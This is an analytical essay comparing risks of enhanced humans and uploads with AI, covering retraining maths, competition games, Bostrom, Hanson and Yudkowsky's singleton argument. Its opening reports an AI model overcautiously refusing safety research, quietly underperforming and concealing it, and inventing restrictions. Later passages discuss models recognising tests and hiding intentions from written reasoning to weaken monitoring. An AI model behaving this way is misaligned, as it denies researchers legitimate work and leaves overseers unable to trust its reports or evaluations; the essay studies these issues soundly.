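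OpenAI found no evidence that the model was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan. The simplest explanation is that it was too cautious about helping, since some of this research involves deliberately producing bad behaviour in order to study it. Reluctance to cause harm is the kind of value Millidge expects an AI to learn from people. Here the model applied it to research intended to prevent harm, and sometimes concealed that it was holding back, whereas a conscientious employee with the same doubts would have refused openly.

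OpenAI's attempts at correction had mixed results. The gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. Researchers found that one of the programs that assigned these rewards had, in certain tests, rated quiet underperformance above both open refusal and completed work. They also found a set of training examples that made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it could do. They could not show that either one had caused the problem. When they subtracted the changes those examples produce from the finished model, the gap disappeared, but this was an experiment, not a normal training method, and it did not reveal the cause.

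Millidge is right that AI developers have far better tools than psychologists, who could not give someone both versions of a task without the first affecting the second, or remove one school lesson from an adult's brain. But OpenAI knew all of the model's training data and rewards, and it still did not foresee the failure or explain it within two and a half months. The failure also slowed safety research, which developers rely on to find and fix other failures.

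### Retraining against an imperfect test

Suppose that a fraction *m* of training runs would produce a dangerous model, and that a test catches a fraction *d* of the dangerous ones and never rejects a safe one. The developer retrains from the start after each failure and releases the first model that passes. The chance that the released model is dangerous is:

*m*(1 − *d*) / (*m*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *m*)

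| Dangerous training runs | Test catches 50% | Test catches 80% | Test catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |

If one in a hundred enhanced people were dangerous and nobody could correct any of them, the risk from a randomly chosen person would be 1%. In the table, an AI does better than that only when most training runs are already safe and the test is very good. These numbers are invented, but retraining isn't enough on its own. The risk also depends on the quality of the test and on the share of training runs that are safe to begin with, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is very low.

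The test may also get worse with use. Millidge notes that when a developer retrains a model until the problem seems to be gone, either the training has removed the problem or the detector now misses it. If each new version starts from the rejected one, training can teach the model to pass the test without changing anything else, which lowers *d*.

Several 2026 reports suggest that *d* is also falling because models increasingly recognise tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that the independent evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested made the results less useful. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, released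 in November, showed more signs of this awareness.

Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do. OpenAI found that models like GPT-6 Astra could sometimes keep their intentions out of their written reasoning when testers told them to, although Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Millidge expected that developers could decode a model's internal states even if its written reasoning became uninformative. They may still manage this, but Transformer reported that an OpenAI safety researcher said there is currently no good substitute for monitoring written reasoning.

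People also behave better when they think someone is watching. A clever candidate for enhancement who wanted power could act generously for years, and no one could read the candidate's thoughts to check.

### How much past behaviour can tell us

Historians know a lot about how people behave when they are rich, frightened or in command of an army. Much of this knowledge is discouraging, but it has allowed societies to develop elections, audits and courts to deal with familiar faults. Advanced AI has a record of only a few years, and each new model may behave differently from the last. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, but only GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research.

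This makes it risky to argue from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newer ones. It also lists a limitation, which is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low in February and low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

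METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had left out of the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

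The review weakens Millidge's case at its most important point. He compares enhanced humans with AIs powerful enough to transform the world, and a model that is safe because it is weak provides little evidence about such AIs. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to private data. METR again judged that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, so limited ability may not keep models safe for much longer.

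Outside inspection of AI developers is at least improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. A government could similarly inspect an enhanced person's laboratory or bank account, but not their mind.

The reassuring part of the human record, like the AI record, may not apply to much more capable minds. Ordinary people can do only limited damage, partly because they need helpers who may refuse or inform on them. Even the worst dictators grew old and died. An enhanced person with an IQ of 145 would still have these limits, but a posthuman might not. The human record therefore supports modest enhancement, of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares propose, much more strongly than the creation of posthumans.

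### Identical copies and varied people

Millidge counts the ability to copy an aligned AI as an advantage, since developers would have to succeed only once. But a flaw in the original would also be in every copy. If an AI has a 2% chance of being dangerous and a company runs 20 copies of it, there is a 2% chance that all of them are dangerous, and otherwise all are safe. Among 20 enhanced people who each have an independent 1% chance of being dangerous, there is an 18% chance that at least one is dangerous, but practically no chance that most of them are.

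The copies are safer if a single dangerous mind could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The people are safer if causing a catastrophe would take a majority, because the others could expose or outvote a dangerous colleague. The calculation assumes that the people's faults are independent, which would be less true if one programme had chosen all their genes using the same scores and raised them in the same institution. Copies of an AI may also behave differently from one another, because each would do different work and respond to different events.

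### What to do with dangerous enhanced people

Millidge asks what would happen if 10% of a group of enhanced people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. Executing them, imprisoning them for life and trying to brainwash them would all be steps towards dystopia. Most people have few objections to switching off or retraining an AI, though Millidge allows that they may be wrong. If AIs do have interests that matter morally, correcting them would raise some of the same objections.

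A free society mostly punishes people for what they do, not for what they are like. It could imprison people who committed crimes and restrict access to dangerous laboratories and weapons for everyone, enhanced or not. That may be enough for people only slightly more able than today's best criminals, but it would be too late for someone who could seize lasting power with their first serious crime.

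The only other protection is to find out how enhanced people behave before creating many of them. Millidge thinks one advantage of the long wait for the first group to grow up is that everyone else would get some warning and early evidence of how the children were turning out. But at his figure of ten million enhanced births a year, about 200 million enhanced people would be born before the oldest turned 20, and if 10% were dangerous, that would be 20 million people.

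A cautious government could start by enhancing 1,000 children and wait for them to grow up. Even if all of them became decent adults, statisticians could be 95% confident only that the rate of dangerous people was below about 0.3%. With ten million births a year, a rate just under that would still produce nearly 30,000 dangerous people annually. A larger trial would reduce the uncertainty, but it would create more people whom nobody could recall if it went badly.

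Developers can test an AI millions of times in a few days, though the results are less informative if it recognises the tests. A trial of enhanced people would have a similar weakness, because it would mostly show how they behaved while others could still restrain them. Finding out how they would use power that nobody could take back would require giving them that power.

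## Competition among enhanced people and their copies

Even if every enhanced person had good values, competition could push them into choices that none of them wanted. A country might enhance its soldiers only because it expected its rivals to do so. An upload might give up music and friendship only because other uploads had done so and charged less for their work. The pressure would be much stronger among uploads, which could copy themselves in moments, than among biological people, who take decades to grow up.

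### Races between countries, companies and families

A simple game shows how the security dilemma that McIntosh describes could work. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to enhance their people. A country that enhances loses 2 points, which stand for money and medical risk. If only one country enhances, it also gains an advantage worth 5 points, and its rival loses 5. If both enhance, the advantages cancel out and each country still loses 2 points. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

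| | B refrains | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A enhances | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

A ends up 3 points better off by enhancing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both enhance and finish with −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither enhanced. The numbers are invented, but the result is the same whenever the advantage of enhancing outweighs the downside. A treaty could keep both countries at 0 if each could check that the other was obeying it. McIntosh doubts that they could, because these technologies have many uses and are likely to spread from governments to small groups and individuals.

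The payoffs change if enhancement also benefits everyone. Suppose enhanced scientists cure diseases and the cures spread, so that each country's programme is worth 3 points to both countries.

| | B refrains | B enhances |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −2, 6 |
| A enhances | 6, −2 | 4, 4 |

Both countries still enhance, but now each finishes with 4 points, and a treaty against enhancement would be a mistake. The advantage over a rival drives the race but cancels out once both countries have joined, so whether the race is good for them depends on whether the shared benefits exceed the cost. In this example, the race does harm if each programme is worth less than 1 point to each country. The shared effect could be negative if enhanced people made catastrophic weapons more likely. At −1 point per programme, each country would finish with −4, and neither would have a reason to stop on its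 own.

Rivalry can also be useful, because it can lead countries to start programmes that benefit everyone. Without an advantage over rivals, neither of two countries would start a programme that cost it 2 points and gave each of them 1.5. A country that started alone would lose half a point, although each would gain a point if both started.

Families face a mixture of the two games. If every child gained 10 IQ points, the best universities would have no more places, and parents would have paid only to keep their children level with everyone else's. But some of those children would become better doctors and engineers, which would help people outside their families. A government that guaranteed every child a minimum level of enhancement might not end the race. McIntosh cites a prediction that richer parents would buy more than the minimum, and that voters would then demand a higher minimum.

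Companies and states would add to the pressure. A firm that refused to sell a profitable enhancement would lose customers to firms that sold it, and some countries might attract business with weak rules, as tax havens do now. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has already run a programme that aimed to keep soldiers mentally capable for at least 96 hours without sleep. McIntosh worries that armies might also weaken soldiers' natural reluctance to kill, and would later have to return those soldiers to ordinary life. A society that made its people gentler would be taking a risk unless its rivals did the same. Competition could therefore discourage moral enhancement while speeding up the other kinds.

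In the tables, the advantage comes at once, but a government that paid for embryo selection would wait about 25 years for the embryos to become adults. If it discounted future benefits at 5% a year, an advantage of 5 points would be worth about 1.5 points today. That is less than the cost, so the government would do better to refrain. Drugs and implants for adults would bring the advantage sooner and give governments more reason to race.

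### Who gets enhanced first

Real competitors would start unequal. McIntosh expects the rich and powerful to get the new technologies first, widening the gap between them and everyone else. The gap might narrow later, because new technologies usually become cheaper as more people buy them, and states that want abler workers have reason to help the poor catch up. But elites might keep the best enhancements for themselves, and some societies might design people for particular kinds of work, making class partly genetic.

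Catching up would be slow if enhancement began with embryos. If it cost $100,000 a child at first and the price halved every five years, families who could pay only $12,500 would wait 15 years. Their children would turn 20 when the first enhanced people were 35 and beginning to run companies, laboratories and government departments. The early group could keep its lead without conspiring, because its members would help write the rules about who else could be enhanced and might sincerely believe that everyone else should wait for more evidence of safety.

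How much a head start matters depends on how quickly it compounds. A group whose wealth grows by 3% a year gains about 34% in ten years. A group of uploads that doubled every 10 days would grow almost 100 billion-fold in a year if nothing held it back. A shortage of computers would stop it long before that, but by then it might have acquired nearly all of them.

The Industrial Revolution is a milder example. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi estimates that it took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. If that country grew by the same factor relative to the rest of the world as Britain did, its share would reach only about 75%, but it would still produce three times as much as all other countries combined. Output is an imperfect measure of power, however. North Korea produces about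 a twentieth as much as South Korea, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

### Security among posthumans

McIntosh argues that politics would continue after people became posthuman. The states, companies and families that paid for enhancement would shape how it was done, and posthumans would inherit their rivalries. Different cultures would also choose different improvements, since a dictator and a free citizen want different things from human nature. McIntosh expects conflicts to become subtler. Someone who could plan many moves ahead might attack a country by causing what looked like an ordinary economic collapse, and people could never rule out that a war was already under way.

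Liberals reply, much as Bostrom did with his comparison to height, that the law could protect people of unequal ability. McIntosh accepts that this might work within a liberal society but points out that the world as a whole is not a liberal society.

McIntosh argues convincingly that enhanced people would still have conflicts of interest, but much less convincingly that these conflicts would be more violent. In the cooperation experiments, more intelligent players kept agreements better when they expected to meet again. McIntosh is also too confident when he considers it virtually certain that attempts to regulate these technologies will fail. He himself notes that only a limited number of states built up nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, and Assadi points out that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning.

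### Bostrom's two scenarios

Evolution has no one who could call it off, unlike most races between countries. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks where it might take a civilisation that avoided every sudden disaster. He considers life's development on Earth from microbes to minds like ours weak evidence for the common assumption that evolution tends towards better forms of life. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of planets, the only people able to think about the question would live on a planet where it survived.

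He uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake, even when these make them less efficient. In both of his scenarios, more efficient competitors displace these agents.

The "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario begins when people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers gradually learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so a market in them develops. An upload can then rent a better arithmetic module than its own to do its accounts, later a language module, and eventually one that makes decisions about its life. Each step makes it more competitive, and uploads that prefer to do their own thinking slowly lose ground to cheaper rivals. The result could be an immensely rich civilisation,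 with networks of modules more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today, but no conscious beings to benefit from it.

Bostrom's concern is that these machines would feel nothing, not that they would run on silicon instead of neurons. The scenario depends on two uncertain assumptions, that modules from different minds can work well together and that unconscious systems can do everything conscious ones do at least as efficiently. Bostrom acknowledges that an arithmetic module might work properly only with a language module shaped to fit it. In that case, minds organised roughly like ours might remain the most efficient.

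In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worthwhile. People enjoy humour, sex, games and friendship because these helped our ancestors survive and have children. In a future economy, the most successful workers might be those who wanted only to do repetitive tasks and used the time others spent with friends to make more copies of themselves.

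Play might survive because it shows off hidden qualities, much as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it. Bostrom gives several reasons not to rely on this. Most such displays attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence of its qualities, with fewer resources, than a song or a joke. Some displays also have little value in themselves. Chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

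### How copying could lower everyone's income

Bostrom had already warned in his FAQ that unlimited copying would reduce uploads to subsistence. In his 2004 paper, he explains that biological people have avoided this for the last two centuries partly because they have far fewer children than they could support, and because children take many years to grow up. Neither limit would apply to uploads. A copy is an adult as soon as it starts running. Even if most uploads did not want to copy themselves, the few that did, together with their copies, would soon outnumber the rest.

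If the economy doubled every 30 days and the upload population every 10, then each month wealth would double, the population would grow eightfold, and average income would fall by three quarters. Uploads that began with incomes 100 times what they needed to survive would be at subsistence in about 100 days. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would go bankrupt.

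*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how a market would push wages down to the cost of running an upload. As long as an upload could earn more than the rent on a computer to run it, someone would profit by making another copy. The copies would lower wages by competing for jobs and raise rents by competing for computers, until the wage just covered the rent and copying was no longer profitable. Biological people could not live on that wage, because food and housing cost much more than running a program.

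The speed of all this depends on how fast factories can make computers. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about uploads since 1994, assumes that their economy would double every month. Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied on Econlib in 2016 that planning rules, scarce materials and any jobs uploads did badly would slow it down, and that he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's present growth rate. If Caplan is right, there would be fewer uploads for many years, but their wages could still fall to subsistence because copying the software would remain much easier than building a computer.

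### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out. Or they might keep their resources, and even grow richer, while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero.

Suppose a eudaemonic group has 99% of the world's resources and grows at 2% a year, while a group that cares only about growth has the other 1% and grows at 3%. The groups will be equal when the extra growth has multiplied the smaller group's relative size by 99:

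(1.03 / 1.02)^t = 99

This gives a *t* of about 470 years. By then others would hold half the world's wealth, even though the eudaemonic group would never have become poorer and would be about 11,000 times richer than at the start.

Now suppose they are uploads, and that the smaller group doubles every 10 days and the larger one every 100. The groups will be the same size after about 74 days, when the larger one has grown by only two thirds. If factories could not keep up and every doubling took 36.5 times as long, so that the smaller group doubled once a year, it would still catch up in about seven years.

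Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the fast-growing group would use up space, matter and energy that others could have used for better lives. People who care mainly about the welfare of existing people may find it much less alarming. But the milder outcome might not last. Once limited resources ended growth, the larger and more efficient group could expand only by taking what belonged to others, and Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic group could protect its property indefinitely.

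People who value conscious life and leisure could try to pay for both with their own money, but Bostrom explains why this might fail even if nobody wanted it to. More productive rivals could rob them or lobby governments for unfair laws. Some of their descendants could also come to prefer growth. If 1% of each generation of copies made that change and none changed back, half the group would have switched after about 70 generations, or less than two years if each generation lasts 10 days. The survival of eudaemonic life is also a public good, like protection from extinction, so each person might leave others to pay for it.

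Bostrom would rather change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. This gets harder as the gap in growth rates widens. Slowing the faster group from 3% growth a year to 2% would require taxing away a third of its growth, but slowing a group that doubles every 10 days to doubling every 100 days would require taxing away nine tenths. A country with such a tax would fall behind countries without one, so Bostrom believes that only a singleton could make it work.

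### What would still apply to biological people

Biological people would also face a race to enhance, unequal access to enhancement and continuing political conflict, though if enhancement began with embryos, the race would move only as fast as children grow up. They would face pressure to work longer hours or take a drug that reduces the need for sleep. But a person cannot hand over so much thinking that no one conscious is left in the body. An implant that made most of someone's decisions would come closest, and even then the brain would still feel pain and pleasure.

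Biological populations can also outgrow their resources, but only if families become much larger. Bostrom gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average. Such a group, starting at 1% of a population, would equal the other 99% after about three generations if the others only replaced themselves and every child survived, stayed in the group and had as many children. In practice, children leave strict communities, and governments would have decades to respond. A group of uploads that started at 1% and doubled every 10 days would equal the other 99% in 66 days if the others did not grow in number.

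Banning uploads would not remove the danger if AIs could own property and copy themselves, since Bostrom's argument about population applies equally to them. The enhancement path avoids this kind of competition only if people keep both uploads and independent AIs under control.

### Whether uploads on low wages could live well

Hanson accepts much of the same economics but is far less gloomy about the result. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world of "ems", his word for uploads. They crowd into a few hot, dense cities, mostly live in virtual reality and work most of the time for wages near subsistence. Most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Biological humans live on the margins, comfortably retired on income from investments in the em economy.

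According to passages from the book quoted on Econlib, most ems would be poor but need not suffer hunger, pain, illness or dirt. They could have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement when they were no longer competitive. Automation would leave them mostly jobs that need some thought. Because poverty would be so common, it would also carry less shame than it does in a rich society. According to another passage on Econlib, wages would differ less because employers could copy the most skilled workers as easily as any others, though wealth might still be very unequal.

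How pleasant this would be depends on what "near subsistence" means. In the review *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. An em that could trade its spare income for free time would have four hours off in every twelve at the higher wage, and about seven minutes at the lower one. Music and friendship could survive at the higher wage, but at the lower one Hanson's world would look much like All-Work-And-No-Fun.

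Caplan doubts that ems would be treated as gently as Hanson expects. Hanson argues that pain is a poor way to motivate skilled workers, since employers today almost never use it. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. How well an em lived would therefore depend less on its wage than on its legal rights, especially the right to leave its employer and the right not to be tortured. Caplan also thinks owners would copy the humblest and most obedient people available, so ems would be less like ordinary people than Hanson's comparisons suggest.

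Hanson has also argued that competition would select for uploads who value life even when it is hard. In a passage reproduced in the online reading guide *Superintelligence 18*, he compares critics of this future to parents who think of disowning their children. He says that foragers despised farming life and farmers despised industrial life, but that we would advise both to look closely at how their descendants lived before rejecting them.

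This is a fair warning against judging too quickly, but the ems' own opinion would be weak evidence. If people who disliked the life stopped making copies, nearly everyone left would say it was worth living, whether or not it had improved. It matters more whether selection favoured real enjoyment or only a willingness to carry on. Enjoyment might win, since people often work better at things they like, but fear of falling behind might motivate them just as well.

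The sociologist James Hughes made a more political objection in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Most people's labour would lose its value, and Hughes did not trust the elites who would control the new wealth to share it. He wanted a guaranteed basic income and a slower transition. Hanson replied that wages could be far above the cost of making an upload only if governments prevented most uploads from existing. He also questioned who would count as poor, since a million copies of one person with a dollar each would be poor individually but, as a family, a thousand times richer than a human with $1,000.

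A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* suggests treating each family of copies as one citizen, with one vote and one basic income however many members it has. Copying would then bring a family no extra votes or basic income, so a welfare system would not go bankrupt in the way Bostrom describes. Other commenters object that copies would grow apart and want to separate, and that efficient families might still take resources from the rest unless some authority stopped them.

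Biological humans would also have to trust ems to respect their property. Hanson expects ems to do so because they would rely on the same banks and courts and would hope to retire too. Caplan answers that ems think so fast that thousands of their years would pass in one of ours. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he puts the risk at about 40% a year. That figure is based on about 100 generations a year. If ems thought a thousand times faster than we do and had a new generation every 25 of their years, there would be 40 generations a year, and the risk would be 18% in the first year and 63% over five years.

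### Cooperation among copies of one mind

Uploads might escape some of this competition by cooperating with their own copies. Shulman calls a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Evolution produced something similar in ants and bees.

Such a group could be far more productive than uploads who each wanted to survive. It could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies, each by a different method, then keep the best one and delete the rest. Ordinary people would resist being deleted, but some already believe they survive if a sufficiently similar mind carries on.

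Copies could also be trusted in ways that strangers cannot. The group could test one mind exhaustively, fill a police force or civil service with copies of it, and replace them from the saved version before their values changed. Two hostile countries could inspect each other with joint teams of copies loyal to each side. If the inspectors were reset to an earlier saved state after each visit, neither country would need to fear losing military secrets to them. A race like the one in the first table might then end in a treaty that both sides could verify.

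The same methods could make a tyranny permanent, since its police would never retire, rebel or change their minds. These methods could also weaken deterrence. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its rival but would lose 90% of its own population when the rival struck back. Ordinary people would be horrified, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies and might accept the loss.

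In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Families and small teams manage it much better than nations. Copies that work in different jobs learn different things, and that knowledge may be impossible to merge into one mind. A group that kept restarting a single version would lose those specialists and much of their innovation. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains more easily. An em could even agree, before anyone created it, that its life would end when it could no longer pay to stay alive.

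Hanson and Shulman agree about more than this suggests, because Hanson also expects most ems to be temporary copies. Shulman thinks copies would accept deletion because they shared the group's aims, while Hanson thinks they would do so because they had agreed to the terms. A copy that changed its mind at the last moment would be a bigger problem for a contract than for a superorganism. Restarting one mind seems best suited to short, repetitive tasks, while Hanson's specialists would have an advantage in long projects that depend on accumulated experience. An economy with both kinds of work might contain many large families of copies, with no single family in control.

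### Whether people would choose the outcome

Bostrom describes dystopian scenarios, but he writes that we have no strong reason to believe or to deny that a dystopian course is the default. He thinks efficient beings without consciousness could be useful to eudaemonic agents if they increased the world's total wealth and did not take over the resources that eudaemonic life needed. Even a war between the two kinds might not end in the extinction of eudaemonic agents, because some could join the winning alliance in return for permanent protection.

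Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Farming is the main historical example. Early farmers had worse nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one decided that humanity should farm. Such a future need not be bad, and many of us are glad to live in the one farming made possible.

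Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a lasting advantage of defence over attack. If competition is certain to win when all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that they are all missing. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no world government lasts, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 70% chance that defence gives no protection if both have failed. The minimum is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29%. To bring it below 1%, someone would have to be nearly 80% confident in each protection, even if the others had failed.

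The calculation assumes that nothing else could stop competition from deciding the outcome, and that humanity survives long enough for it to matter. If competition without any of the three had only a 50% chance of producing a future nobody wanted, the 29% would fall to about 15%, which is still too high to dismiss.

A strong defence would let a community ignore its rivals without having to govern them. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over most good land elsewhere, because the sea kept farmers away. This protection lasted only until other people learned to build ships that could reach the islands.

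## Whether a superintelligent AI is needed to keep the peace

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that lasting peace among very powerful minds would probably take something stronger than a natural barrier, namely a superintelligent AI able to stop any of them from harming the rest. Joined to Bostrom's work on evolution, the argument has four premises:

1. Among many very powerful agents, some will attack or abuse others.
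2. The victims cannot count on defence to protect them.
3. Only a singleton can stop the attackers and abusers, and steer long-run selection away from outcomes that almost nobody wants.
4. Only a superintelligent AI could be a singleton worth trusting.

If all four are true, a society of enhanced humans would need AI oversight even if most of its members behaved well. Bostrom argues that only a singleton would be enough, but he does not argue that the singleton must be an AI.

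### The deck of cards

*Creating Friendly AI* discusses the problem using Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as uploads in "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. The polises are at peace. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why being free, immortal and rich made everyone peaceful, when a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

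He also doubted that such a world could arise from ours. Suppose each AI that passes human intelligence founds its own community with its own rules, and people choose where to live. Most of these AIs are good, but sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it seizes everyone in the solar system who is not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

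Weak defences would leave communities open to conquest. Perfect defences would prevent that, but they would also stop outsiders from intervening if a community's rulers created trillions of conscious beings and tortured them.

In the Sysop Scenario, one AI is the operating system beneath every community in human space. People can do what they like with the matter they own, but the command fails if they try to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. Those who prefer to stay biological can keep the Earth, though even there the AI watches for anyone who builds a mind to torment it. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the solar system equally among everyone alive and making anyone who created a new citizen give it enough computing power to live on, to prevent people from copying themselves into poverty.

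Most people would hesitate to give anyone so much power. Yudkowsky argued that humans abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that other minds need not share this trait. He saw no good reason for a benevolent AI not to become as powerful as possible, as fast as possible, but said this conclusion depended strictly on the assumption that power corrupts only humans.

Yudkowsky treated the Sysop as a means, to be judged by its predicted results. If someone showed that no aggressor or torturer would appear, or that a Sysop would not help, there would be no reason to have one. It might also turn out that no single entity can be trusted with power, or that people who hate living under a Sysop would suffer more than the victims it rescued. Facts like these would favour many independent civilisations instead, and he wanted the AI, not its programmers, to weigh them.

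Yudkowsky later disowned much of this work. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that his younger self had not got the theory of friendly AI right, "not even close", though he could see in it the foundations of his new proposal. He did not name the 2001 book there, but a later forum thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, reports that he insists the book is obsolete, and a commenter says that the 2004 proposal largely replaced it. He has also told readers of his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. These judgments mainly concern how to give an AI good aims. The deck of cards argument is about what would happen without such an AI, so it needs a separate answer.

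### The chance of at least one aggressor

Suppose that *n* agents could each launch a catastrophic attack, and that each has a chance *p* of ever doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This calculation gave 63% for a million people with a one in a million chance each. A much smaller group is just as dangerous if its members are less reliable. With 1,000 agents and a *p* of 0.1%, the chance is again about 63%.

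| Chance per agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Each agent's chance of attacking would have to be under about one in 100,000 to keep the total risk below 1% among 1,000 agents. Few people could honestly promise that about themselves, let alone about their descendants. If the 0.1% were a yearly chance, the 63% would be the risk for a single year, and the risk over five years would exceed 99%.

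The formula assumes that the agents decide independently, but people who share a culture also share faults and virtues, which makes a lone aggressor less likely and several at once more likely. Fear can have a worse effect. A state that expects a rival to attack may strike first, so one aggressor can create others.

The value of *p* also depends on what the agents want. Assadi cites an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that growing wealth should make war less attractive, because people value each extra dollar less as they get richer. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of wealth and can fight a war with an even chance of ending up with 200 or 10. The average outcome is 105, so someone who cared only about total wealth would fight. If each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the ruler, which is roughly how people seem to value money, the war is worth only as much as a guaranteed 45 units,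 so the ruler will stay at peace. As Assadi notes, this way of valuing wealth is a fact about present human psychology that might change, and an upload whose only aim was growth would fight.

Each of Yudkowsky's cards also stood for an AI that ran a whole community, not an enhanced individual. Only agents who could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped them count towards *n*. There might be no such agents among people with IQs of 145 living under ordinary laws, but a great many among posthumans.

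Finally, the formula leaves out defence and policing. If the other agents stop a fraction *s* of attacks, *p* shrinks to *p*(1 − *s*). Stopping 99 attacks out of 100 would cut the risk from 63% to about 1%, but if the risk were 1% every year, the total would climb back to 63% within a century. Policing therefore has to improve faster than the weapons do, though it never has to become perfect. If the yearly risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the total over all future time would be about 18%.

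### Vulnerable worlds and recipes for ruin

In 2019 Bostrom made a similar argument about inventions, which he called the vulnerable world hypothesis. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a new idea or technology. Most have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could build at home. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually gain capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it first leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from preparing an attack, the world has no dependable way to solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so much that some would use such a weapon.

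Each draw from Bostrom's urn is a new weapon, rather than a new agent as in Yudkowsky's deck. A black ball would suddenly raise *n*, the number of actors able to cause a catastrophe, from a few governments to millions of people. Enhancement could add to both dangers, because more capable people would invent things faster and more of them could use what others had invented. They might also find defences sooner.

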